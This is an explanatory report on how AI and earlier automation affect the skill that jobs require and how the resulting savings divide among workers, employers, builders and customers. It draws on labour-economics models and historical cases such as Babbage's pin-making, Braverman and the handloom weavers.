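# Automation, deskilling and who captures the value when AI replaces workers

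## What do "deskilling" and "capturing value" mean?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. A machine usually takes over some of a worker's tasks rather than the whole job at once, and people continue to do the rest. Modern artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, has extended automation to office and professional work, such as answering customers, drafting documents and reading scans. People tend to argue about whether the remaining work requires more skill or less, and about who gets the money saved. Both arguments are harder than they need to be because "deskilling" and "value" each have more than one meaning.

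### Jobs and the people who do them

Economists who study automation usually start from the task. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as part of a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Workers apply skills to tasks in exchange for wages; a skill produces nothing on its own. At an airport, for example, machines now dispense boarding passes and assign seats, but the gate agent still uses a computer to find other flights for passengers. A job is a bundle of tasks, and *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that these can be very different from one another. A radiologist reads X-rays but also talks to patients and manages staff, and a plumber fixes pipes but also estimates costs and orders supplies.

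"Deskilling" can refer to a change in a job or in a person. Harry Braverman, whose 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* made the idea famous, was writing about the degradation of work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" to mean the atrophy of a learner's skill after long disuse. To keep these senses separate, this report uses "deskilling" for a change in a job that lowers the skill it requires, and "skill loss" for a decline in what a person can do unaided, or a failure to learn it in the first place.

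Deskilling and skill loss can each happen without the other. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine an airline tool called the Aviation Maintenance Automator. Cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat feed an AI system, which guides even an uncertified worker through inspecting and repairing an aircraft. Certified mechanics would lose none of their skill, but the job would be deskilled because it would require only basic competence with tools and a willingness to follow directions. The airline would have no reason to keep paying for certification, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the mechanics' pay would fall even if the airline hired more of them.

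*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents the reverse case in an economic model of a firm that gives a task to AI and keeps a worker to step in when the AI fails. The firm chooses how closely to involve the worker. If it leaves the task to the AI and the AI works, the worker does less and loses skill through passive reliance. The job has not become any easier, though, because the worker must still do the task alone when the AI fails. In the model, a more reliable AI gives the worker less practice at working without it, so the firm must involve the worker more to keep their skill steady. If the worker is less proficient than the AI, that involvement slows current output.

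The two problems need different remedies. Practice can restore a faded skill, and *AI as Teammate* describes this as the most straightforward response in principle, but it doesn't help the mechanic whose employer can now hire anyone who can use a screwdriver. The mechanic's pay is also at risk immediately, whereas the fallback worker may receive full pay for years while their skill fades. Over time, one problem can lead to the other, because people who do only the simpler version of a job get worse at the harder one.

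The labour market rewards expertise, which is narrower than skill in general. Acemoglu and colleagues use "skills" for broad capabilities such as analytical reasoning or dexterity, and "expertise" for the know-how that a specific task requires. Expertise earns a premium only while some valuable activity needs it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both keep traffic from hitting people, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. A machine can destroy the premium by doing the expert task itself or by letting novices do it. It can also take over only the easy tasks and raise the pay for the remaining expertise.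 Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) centres on this possibility.

### The parties, and ten support agents

Several groups have a claim on whatever a new system saves. *Operators* are the workers who run the system, supervise it or work alongside it. The *deployer* is the firm that uses the system in its own work and usually employs the operators. The *builder* is the person or firm that designs, trains or supplies the system. *Customers* buy what the deployer sells.

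The word "builder" covers people whose interests differ. Bowman and Ambrosini (2003), in *What Does Value Mean and How Is It Created, Maintained and Destroyed?*, observe that value means something different to each group around a firm. For a customer, it is the gap between what a product is worth to them and its price. Employees supply their capacity to work and want a good return for it. Investors put in money to get more back, and shareholders hold a legal claim on any surplus the firm makes. On this account, an engineer at an AI company is closer to a support agent than to the company's owners, because the engineer and the agent both sell their work. Licence income belongs to the company, and an engineer receives some of it only through salary, a bonus or shares. Many engineers do hold shares, so the same person can be both an employee and an owner.

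In *The Added-Value Theory of Business* (strategy+business), the business scholars Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff describe parties as cooperating to create value and competing to capture it. Value capture, in this sense, is the division of a technology's gains among workers, customers, and those who build and deploy it.

Suppose ten support agents each earn 4,000 a month, in any currency, and together handle 10,000 cases. The deployer then licenses an AI system that lets six agents handle the same 10,000 cases. The monthly wage bill falls from 40,000 to 24,000, a saving of 16,000. The licence costs 4,000, which leaves 12,000.

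That 12,000 could go to the six agents, raising their pay by half to 6,000 each. The deployer could instead keep it as profit, or pass it on to customers by cutting the price by 1.20 a case. Suppose customers paid 5 a case at the start, the number and quality of cases stay fixed, and the deployer has no other costs.

| | Monthly pay per agent | Deployer's profit | Price per case | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
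| Before AI, ten agents | 4,000 | 10,000 | 5.00 | 80% |
| Six agents get the 12,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 5.00 | 78% |
| Deployer gets it | 4,000 | 22,000 | 5.00 | 52% |
| Customers get it | 4,000 | 10,000 | 3.80 | 71% |

The labour share is the fraction of output or national income that goes to workers as pay. For a single firm, output here means value added, which is revenue minus what the firm buys from others (in this case, the licence). A national figure would also count the wages the builder pays its own staff.

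Real outcomes are likely to be mixtures. If each of the six remaining agents gets a raise of 500 and the deployer keeps the rest, the raises use up 3,000 of the 12,000 gain. *Wage pass-through*, the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, is then a quarter. It would be 19% if measured against the gross saving of 16,000, so the figure depends on which gain is used. The remaining agents' pay has risen by an eighth, but the labour share has dropped from 80% to 59%.

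The table also leaves out the losses of the four agents who leave, which don't appear in the deployer's accounts. Suppose each agent is out of work for three months and then finds a job at 3,200 a month. Together they lose 48,000 in wages over those three months, which equals four months of the deployer's savings from the AI after paying for the licence. After that, each agent earns 800 a month less than before, a combined loss of 3,200 a month.

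Customers get the same 10,000 answers as before, so society gains nothing extra until the four displaced workers produce something elsewhere. If they never do, and we ignore the value of their free time, their 16,000 of pay has only moved, with 4,000 going to the builder and 12,000 to whoever captures the rest. The case for calling automation productive therefore depends on displaced people finding other useful work, which the deployer's calculation leaves out.

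### What settles the split

All three ways of dividing the 12,000 add up, so the choice between them must depend on something other than arithmetic. One starting point is each party's *outside option*, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. An agent who could earn 3,200 elsewhere has an outside option of 3,200. The other 800 of the agent's pay is *rent*, which is income above what is needed to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use.

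Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, write a wage as a base wage multiplied by a rent factor of at least one, which is 1.25 for this agent. Their definition of rent excludes extra pay for hazards or unpleasant conditions, such as a night-shift supplement. It also excludes high pay for specialised skills, such as a surgeon's salary if any other hospital would match it. Worker rents can come from bargaining, licensing rules, norms about fair pay, or "efficiency wages", which an employer sets above the going rate to encourage effort or keep staff. Owners can also earn rents. If the builder would keep the service running for 1,500 a month, 2,500 of the licence fee is rent.

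CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* illustrates the value of an outside option with a bargain between a worker and a firm called Bunker. They have 220 units to divide, which the worker takes as quality of life and the firm as profit. The worker could get 50 by leaving town and Bunker could get 60 without the worker, so they are bargaining over the remaining 110. Bunker makes the first offer, 51, which is just enough to keep the worker, and takes 169. If the worker's outside option rises to 80, perhaps because the government pays for training or nearby firms offer better jobs, Bunker has to offer 81 and keeps 139. The worker gets more without being more productive, and the total is still 220.

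A party's scarcity limits how much value it can capture. Brandenburger and Nalebuff, in an essay in strategy+business, define a party's added value as the total value with that party in the game minus the total without it, and claim that under unfettered competition nobody gets more than this. Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, derive the same limit for firms under certain conditions. Brandenburger and Nalebuff give the example of laptop glass. There would be no laptops without strong, light glass, so glass as a whole is worth an enormous amount. But several firms make it and a computer maker would hardly miss any one of them, so each firm's added value is only pennies per machine. A supplier whose glass broke slightly less often could have an added value of dollars per machine.

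Support agents can be in the same position as the glass makers. Somebody has to handle the cases that the AI cannot, and the whole 10,000 may depend on it. But if a newcomer can learn the work in a week, no single agent is worth more to the deployer than the trouble of replacing them. An agent who can settle disputes that the others would lose is worth more, like the tougher glass.

A party's added value limits what it can capture but doesn't determine its share. In the CORE bargain, the worker's added value is 220 minus 60, or 160, and Bunker's is 220 minus 50, or 170. These add up to 330, one and a half times the 220 there is to divide. The two limits leave a range of possible deals, and bargaining determines which one the parties reach. In CORE's version, Bunker gets nearly everything because it moves first.

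Competition narrows the range at every stage of the supply chain. The 4,000 licence fee was an assumption. If there were only one builder, the deployer would gain by paying anything up to 16,000 rather than going back to ten agents. If a second builder offers an equally good system for 4,000, the first cannot charge more. The deployer faces competition too. Its wages and licence now cost 2.80 a case, down from 4.00 for wages alone. If its rivals can license the same system, they can undercut it until most of the saving has gone to customers. If customers find it hard to switch, the deployer can keep its price at 5.

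Competition between employers similarly helps workers capture value, though unevenly. Caldwell and Danieli (2022) note in *Outside Options in the Labor Market* that under perfect competition, workers can always find an equally attractive job elsewhere, so their wages equal what they add to output. In practice, the next best job may be far away or require different skills, and two equally productive people can earn different wages because one cannot commute.

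Bargaining power also depends on whether people act together. If one of the six agents quits, the deployer has to find cover for about 1,670 cases a month, but if all six stop work at once, it has 10,000 unanswered customers and an AI system that cannot finish the job without them. *Value creation versus value capture* traces value capture to "perceived power relationships" between buyers and sellers. Perception seems to matter because agents who do not know how hard they would be to replace will probably settle for less than they could have had.

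Wages and licence fees are negotiated by contract, and whatever is left goes to the deployer's shareholders because they own the company. If the six agents owned the deployer as a cooperative, they would receive the 12,000 even with their wages frozen at 4,000, unless competition forced them to pass it on to customers. They would still pay the builder 4,000 a month.

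## When does automating part of a job lower the pay of those who still do it?

The pay of the six support agents who remain after the AI is deployed depends partly on which tasks they keep. They are harder to replace if they handle disputed bills and the AI handles password resets than if those tasks are swapped, although the deployer could save the same amount either way.

### Fewer tasks, more output

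In the standard economic account of automation, the *task model*, moving tasks to machines pulls pay in two directions. Workers contribute a smaller part of the output, so a smaller part of the revenue goes to them (the *displacement effect*). But the machines do their tasks more cheaply, so each worker turns out more (the *productivity effect*). In Autor and Thompson's version of the model, one line holds both effects:

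pay = (1 − α) × price of the output × output per worker

Suppose α, the share of a job's tasks that machines do, rises from zero to one half. Workers then keep half of the revenue they bring in, so their pay rises only if revenue per worker more than doubles. Doubling output may not be enough, because selling twice as much usually means accepting a lower price.

Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, find that when the stock of machines is fixed, automation reduces employment and may reduce wages, while new tasks that suit people better than machines have the opposite effects. Workers fare better when firms can easily get more machines, and Autor and Thompson note that average wages then generally rise.

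Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work in 1980. Computers took over much of it, but the two groups' pay then moved in opposite directions. The task model implies that occupations that lose similar amounts of work to computers should fare alike, because it includes the number of tasks but not how hard each one is for the people in the job.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

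Autor and Thompson explain the difference by adding expertise to the model. They rank tasks on a single scale of expertise, starting with generic tasks that almost any adult can do, such as packing a light box or greeting a customer. Workers can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation combines generic tasks with harder ones, and each worker in it must do every task that machines don't. Some tasks are hard to delegate. For example, professionals who travel for work have to keep their own receipts because only they know what each expense was for. Under these assumptions, the hardest task left to people determines who can enter the occupation.

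In the model, machines take over expert tasks in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. Until they can do an occupation's hardest task, its workers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks and produce more. Their pay rises because outsiders still can't do the hardest task and so can't compete with them. Once machines can do that task too, any worker in the economy can do what is left. Newcomers enter the occupation, and pay drops in one step to the level of other jobs that need no expertise, even though the machines have advanced only slightly.

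Employment moves the opposite way from pay. An occupation gains workers when automation removes its last expert task. If automation removes only the easier tasks, the occupation cannot grow because no one else qualifies for it, and its employment falls relative to the first. This decline is only relative, since in the formal model the number of experts stays the same and none of them loses a job.

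The pay rise depends on demand. Autor and Thompson assume that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output for the occupation's share of the economy to grow. If customers wanted little more, the price of that output could fall far enough to cancel the gain. In their model, no advance benefits everyone, because each one makes some people's expertise worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI.

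### Two kinds of clerk

Computers took over much of accounting clerks' bookkeeping, leaving them with problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson's US figures, with pay adjusted for inflation, follow the predicted pattern.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
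|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks were initially better paid than accounting clerks, but their pay fell by 13% as their numbers nearly tripled.

Two occupations are weak evidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303. They scored the expertise in each task from the words in its description, so that they didn't have to judge its content. Specialists develop short terms for things they discuss often, so a word that is rare in general use and belongs mostly to one field suggests expertise. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is used mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is also uncommon but doesn't qualify because it appears in law, medicine, journalism and other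 fields. They based the scores on a guide to word frequency in school and college texts and corrected them using a list of words that ten-year-olds know.

The method scores some tasks too low. The physicists' task of devising "procedures for physical testing of materials" scores low because its description uses ordinary words, and managers' tasks score low because their descriptions are vague. Even so, the scores alone account for about a third of the variation in average pay between occupations in 1980 and almost half in 2018.

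Autor and Thompson studied how jobs had changed by comparing two US government catalogues of job tasks, from 1977 and 2018. The catalogues rarely describe the same task in the same words, so the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough neighbour in 2018, and otherwise as removed. They counted a 2018 task as new if it had no close neighbour in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained that of entering data into computer systems. The researchers set the cut-off for closeness after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

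In occupations whose remaining tasks came to require more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between occupations) was associated with about 1.8% more pay and 5.1% less employment. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3.3% more pay and 14% more employment, as the older task model would predict. These relationships are statistically clear, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2.3% of the variation in employment growth.

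Autor and Thompson then tried to isolate the effect of computers. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977, and used this to predict changes in pay and employment. Pay fell where the routine tasks had required more expertise than the rest of the job, and rose where they had required less. The employment prediction held up only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and lathe operators. Automation and foreign trade had removed most of the work in these jobs, whereas in the model every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do.

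Autor and Thompson concede that there is another plausible explanation for what happened to accounting clerks. Software may have made each clerk so productive that employers ran out of bookkeeping for them to do. This would cut jobs without making qualified clerks scarcer, so it gives no reason for an individual clerk's pay to rise. But average pay could still rise if the lowest-paid clerks were the ones who left. Autor and Thompson's data are too imprecise to separate changes in pay for the same kind of worker from changes in who does the job, and they call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

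### Winners and losers in the same office

To find out who gains within an occupation, a model has to let its workers differ. In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount in it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, drop the single ranking and give each worker a separate skill level for every task. A lawyer can be excellent with documents and poor with clients, or the reverse. When machines take over one task, workers spread the time they save across the others in proportion to each one's importance. Apart from random shocks, a worker who stays in the occupation sees this change:

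change in log pay = occupation-wide effect + s × (average skill at remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

The occupation-wide effect combines displacement and productivity. The variable *s* is the share of the worker's time that the automated task used to take. Skills are also in logs, so small differences in them are roughly percentage differences.

Suppose two lawyers each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. One has a skill of 1.2 with documents and 0.8 with clients, and the other has the reverse, so they earn the same. If AI takes over the documents and the occupation-wide effect is zero, the document specialist's log pay falls by 0.2, a cut of about 18%. The client specialist gains about 22%, even though both lawyers had the same occupational exposure to AI.

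Freund and Mann estimated people's skills from career histories in a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. The researchers sorted about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 categories and simulated what would happen if language models took over the most exposed ones, which mostly involve processing information.

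In the simulation, office workers who specialise in processing information leave for their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Their colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. People who had avoided these jobs because they were bad at the paperwork now enter them and gain the most. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, largely because different people now hold the jobs. The accounting clerks' higher average pay could therefore hide losses among the people who were clerks in 1980.

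Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, as if customers would buy any amount at the going rate. This makes the results look better for the people who stay. If AI lowered the price of office services across the economy, the occupation-wide effect could turn negative and cancel their gains. Two other assumptions make the results look worse for workers. Skills never change, so the document specialist cannot learn to handle clients, and the AI is only just good enough to be worth using, so it adds little to productivity. The differences between colleagues also depend on occupations combining several tasks, because if each consisted of a single task, everyone who stayed in one would see the same change in pay.

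### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

How a firm designs an AI tool affects which tasks are left for people. Acemoglu and colleagues group technologies into five types by how they affect the value of workers' expertise.

| Type | What it does | Example | Value of existing workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Speeds up workers at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Could rise or fall |
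| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automating | Moves a task from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | Clip-on blood-oxygen meter | Often falls, while newcomers gain |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

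The first two types have an uncertain effect on pay because faster work can lower the price of the output by more than it raises the quantity. If the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, installers earn less despite having better tools.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator, the hard-hat system that guides uncertified workers through repairs, is an automating tool. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with two other imaginary tools. One, the AMT Assistant (AMT is short for aircraft mechanics and technicians), works with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data. It recommends tests and procedures, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. This relieves mechanics of an easy task and helps them tackle rare faults they could not have handled before. It also lets junior mechanics do work that used to require long experience, so senior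 mechanics may face more competition. The Assistant is therefore partly task-creating and partly levelling, and its effect on a senior mechanic's pay depends on which effect is stronger.

The third tool, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It creates demand for new expertise, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume there are hardly any existing spacecraft technicians whose pay the trainees could undercut. They admit that this case is unusual and that today's trainees may object when a later version of the tool makes it easier for others to follow them.

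New tasks help workers' pay only if they require scarce expertise. Data science barely existed as an occupation before 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery, which paid less because people can learn the work quickly. New expert work may also go to people other than those whose work was automated. After 1980, automation mostly removed production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more education.

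Acemoglu and colleagues call only the task-creating type unambiguously "pro-worker". The economist Joshua Gans complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that their paper leaves the term unclear. It is hard to define partly because a technology can hurt workers already in a job while helping those who enter it. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets or hold a taxi medallion (a city permit). The number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. Established drivers lost out, but many newcomers took the work because it was better than their alternatives.

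### When AI makes the task itself easier

A model of the whole labour market can include both groups. In Althoff and Reichardt's (2026) *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or *simplify* it so that it requires less skill. Workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal). More skill raises output in any task, but workers who fall short of a task's requirements face a further penalty that grows quickly with the gap. Simplification shrinks this penalty. Workers who already met the requirements gain nothing directly and face more competition.

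Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to estimate what AI could do to each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate case, AI can do 22.4% of tasks by itself and saves workers an average of 25.2% of their time. When a skill requirement falls, it most often falls by one step on a seven-step scale.

In this scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Automation and faster work produce most of the rise in average wages, while simplification produces most of the fall in inequality. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, the same pattern Autor and Thompson found among the inventory clerks.

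These results are compatible with the certified aircraft mechanics losing pay. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that although the Automator would cut the mechanics' pay, it would probably also open the job to people who now earn less elsewhere. Inequality can fall partly because experts lose their premium.

The forecast of higher average wages depends heavily on the assumption that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, which they estimate from current use and find to be highest for lower-skill workers, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The pay ratio still falls, by 15%, so the prediction about inequality depends less on that assumption. AI that raised skill requirements would instead push the ratio up.

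The assumption that AI simplifies work has some support outside the model. Althoff and Reichardt cite experiments in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI. They also find that, since 2022, the wording of US job adverts has become less specialised in the occupations where they predict more simplification. By early 2026, an occupation with one standard deviation more predicted simplification had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations on the study's expertise index, relative to others. This suggests that employers are asking for less expertise, though it does not show that pay has fallen. Some of the change could come from employers using chatbots to write the adverts.

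### Automating to escape high wages

Autor and Thompson, Freund and Mann, and Althoff and Reichardt all assume competitive labour markets. None of their models includes workers who earn rents, such as the support agent who makes 4,000 a month and could get only 3,200 elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have more reason to automate jobs whose wages include a rent. A firm deciding whether to replace a worker compares the cost of the machine with the worker's wage. For the economy as a whole, the relevant comparison is with what the worker could produce in another job, which is less than the wage if the wage includes a rent. Suppose a machine that does the agent's work costs 3,800 a month to build and run, and the agent earns 4,000. A deployer that minimises its costs replaces the agent and saves 200. The agent moves to the job that pays 3,200 and loses 800. Together they are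 600 worse off, because the economy has spent 3,800 to free up labour worth 3,200.

If the agent could earn 4,000 anywhere, none of that pay would be rent, and a machine costing 3,800 would produce a real saving of 200. The argument therefore depends on how much of the pay in automated jobs was rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this for the United States from 1980 to 2016, using indirect measures such as pay differences between industries for similar workers, the pay people lost after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. They found that the jobs workers lost to automation had paid about 35% more than those workers' next best options. Within the groups most exposed to automation, the largest pay losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where a loss of unusually good jobs would show up.

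By their estimate, the cost savings from automation would have raised US productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of that gain. The period includes industrial robots and office software but ends before generative AI. If some of the apparent rent was pay for skills that the data don't measure, the offset was smaller.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation doesn't change the rent factor of the remaining tasks, so workers who keep their jobs also keep their premium over the base wage. Automation can still lower their pay indirectly, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which can reduce the base wage for the whole group.

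The result would change if workers and firms bargained efficiently over both pay and employment because, as Acemoglu and Restrepo note, employment would then stay at the efficient level. The agent in the example could offer to work for 3,700, which would leave the deployer no reason to buy a machine for 3,800. The agent would still earn 500 more than in the next-best job, and the economy would avoid the wasteful investment. But the threat of replacement would have cut the agent's pay by 300, even though the deployer never bought the machine.

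## What did earlier automation do to operators' skills and pay?

An employer can make a job cheaper just by dividing it, without a machine or even the threat of one. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage observed that the division of labour lets an employer buy "precisely that quantity" of skill each process needs. Someone who makes a whole article must be skilled enough for its hardest step, and earns the same high rate while doing the easy ones.

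Suppose ten craftsmen each work ten hours a day at 5 an hour, for a daily wage bill of 500. Each spends two hours on work that only a craftsman can do and eight on work that a labourer would do for 2 an hour. If the employer collects the skilled work into two jobs, two craftsmen can do it for 100 a day, and eight labourers can do the rest for 160. The wage bill drops from 500 to 260, although nobody works faster. Two craftsmen keep their pay, and the other eight have to find another employer who still needs a craftsman all day.

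Babbage's example was pin-making, where wages ran from 4½ pence a day for a boy to 6 shillings for the man who tinned the pins. He calculated that pins would cost nearly four times as much if one fully skilled person made the whole pin. According to *Industrial and Commercial History*, he later found much the same point in the work of an Italian economist. Babbage also applied the idea to mental work. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of new French mathematical tables so that a handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a few good calculators prepared the numbers, and sixty to eighty people who mostly knew only how to add and subtract did the rest. Separating out the simple work also makes it easier to mechanise, and Babbage wanted his calculating engine to do the work of that last group.

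Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, tried to separate the effect of machines from the effect of dividing the work. They used a survey that the US Congress ordered in the early 1890s. Government agents recorded every step in making several hundred products, such as 100 pairs of men's lace shoes, by both modern factory methods and older hand methods. The researchers matched 4,398 steps across the two methods and graded the workers by their job titles. On average, skilled workers accounted for 44% of the working time under hand methods and 13% in the factories. Less skilled workers did about 36% of the steps in the factories than under hand methods.

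Just over half of the factory steps used steam or another source of power. Factory owners chose which steps to mechanise, and their workers may have influenced that choice, so simply comparing powered and unpowered steps could mislead. Atack and colleagues therefore used the verbs describing each hand task to predict whether the factory used power for it, since engineers of the time knew how to mechanise only some activities. By this estimate, power accounts for only 16% of the deskilling. The division of labour accounts for considerably more, and even the steps still done by hand in factories went largely to less skilled workers.

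The survey probably exaggerates how far deskilling had gone in manufacturing as a whole, because its agents looked for the most advanced factories. The comparison also leaves out steps that existed only in the factory, and it includes almost none of the clerks, managers and engineers who worked away from the production line.

### Braverman and his critics

Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, made those office workers central to his argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time and then has to get work out of it. A craftsman who alone knows how to do a job can also decide how long it should take. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" in the decades around 1900, proposed that managers collect this knowledge, keep it in a planning department and hand it back as detailed instructions.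 Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He argued that machinery completes the separation, because a machine's design fixes the order and pace of the work. In his account, knowledge of the work becomes concentrated among planners, and employers can then fill most jobs at the wages of untrained workers.

Critics objected that Braverman tracked lost skills more carefully than new ones. Factories needed electricians, toolmakers and maintenance staff, and even a mechanised job can require more of the skill that remains. Braverman also deliberately left out workers' views and organisation, which made management look more successful than it was. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), pointed out that managers often leave skilled workers a good deal of discretion because they depend on their goodwill.

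The choice of baseline also matters, because almost any later job looks like a decline from independent craftsmanship, and many people were never craftsmen. In the survey that Atack and colleagues used, semi-skilled and common labourers already did about 56% of the work under the old hand methods. But the long-run trend in England supports Braverman. Equitable Growth's *Blog You Should Read* (2014) reports an estimate by Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf that unskilled people made up about 25% of England's manual workers in 1550 and 45% in 1850.

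Braverman seems to have been right that employers can gain from reducing the knowledge a job requires, and that many did. Their success and the effect on pay have varied widely between trades.

### The handloom weavers

The handloom weavers of Britain are the standard example of workers ruined by a machine, but the earlier mechanization of spinning had made them prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand at home. From about 1780 to 1800, they enjoyed what historians call a golden age. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including many of the displaced spinners.

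Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry show what happened next. Pay is weekly, in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 | 124 |
| Average weekly pay, both groups | 200 | 108 |

By 1830 a handloom weaver's weekly pay was down to 75 pence. Weavers had also gone from a four-day week in the good years to perhaps six days of 14 to 16 hours, so their hourly pay fell even further than their weekly pay. The historical record is imperfect because weavers were paid by the piece, their output varied, and some of the evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries they had petitioned for. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse.

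The power loom may not have caused all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a weaver at home, and only by the mid-1820s could it do the work of seven or eight. Even at that speed, all the power looms of 1820 would have replaced about 106,000 of the 240,000 handloom weavers, and piece rates for muslin in Bolton had been falling since 1800. Much of the early fall in pay probably came from the number of people who had entered an easily learned trade, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

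Handloom weavers were slow to leave their trade. Some didn't want to give up their independence for factory discipline, but they also had few alternatives. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Cotton factory workers' real pay also fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 as prices rose. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce the number of workers employers needed, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* explaining that he had changed his mind.

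### Wages and output across Britain

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that British workers as a whole, not just the weavers, gained very little for several decades. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class just as that period was ending.

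| | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the eventual rise in wages to saving by the owners of capital. Using the new inventions required building mills and machines, which raised the demand for capital. Capital was scarce, and its owners' rate of return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share of national income fell from around 60% to about half. But owners saved and invested much of their profit, until there was enough capital per worker for wages to rise with output. By about 1900 labour's share had returned to around 60%.

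Allen built a model of this process that reproduces both phases. Other historians blame bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised the price of food, and the Corn Laws, which restricted imports of grain, kept it high until 1846. Allen thinks these events may have been incidental because the model fits without them. That is not a strong reason to dismiss them, since half of the period when wages stagnated was wartime.

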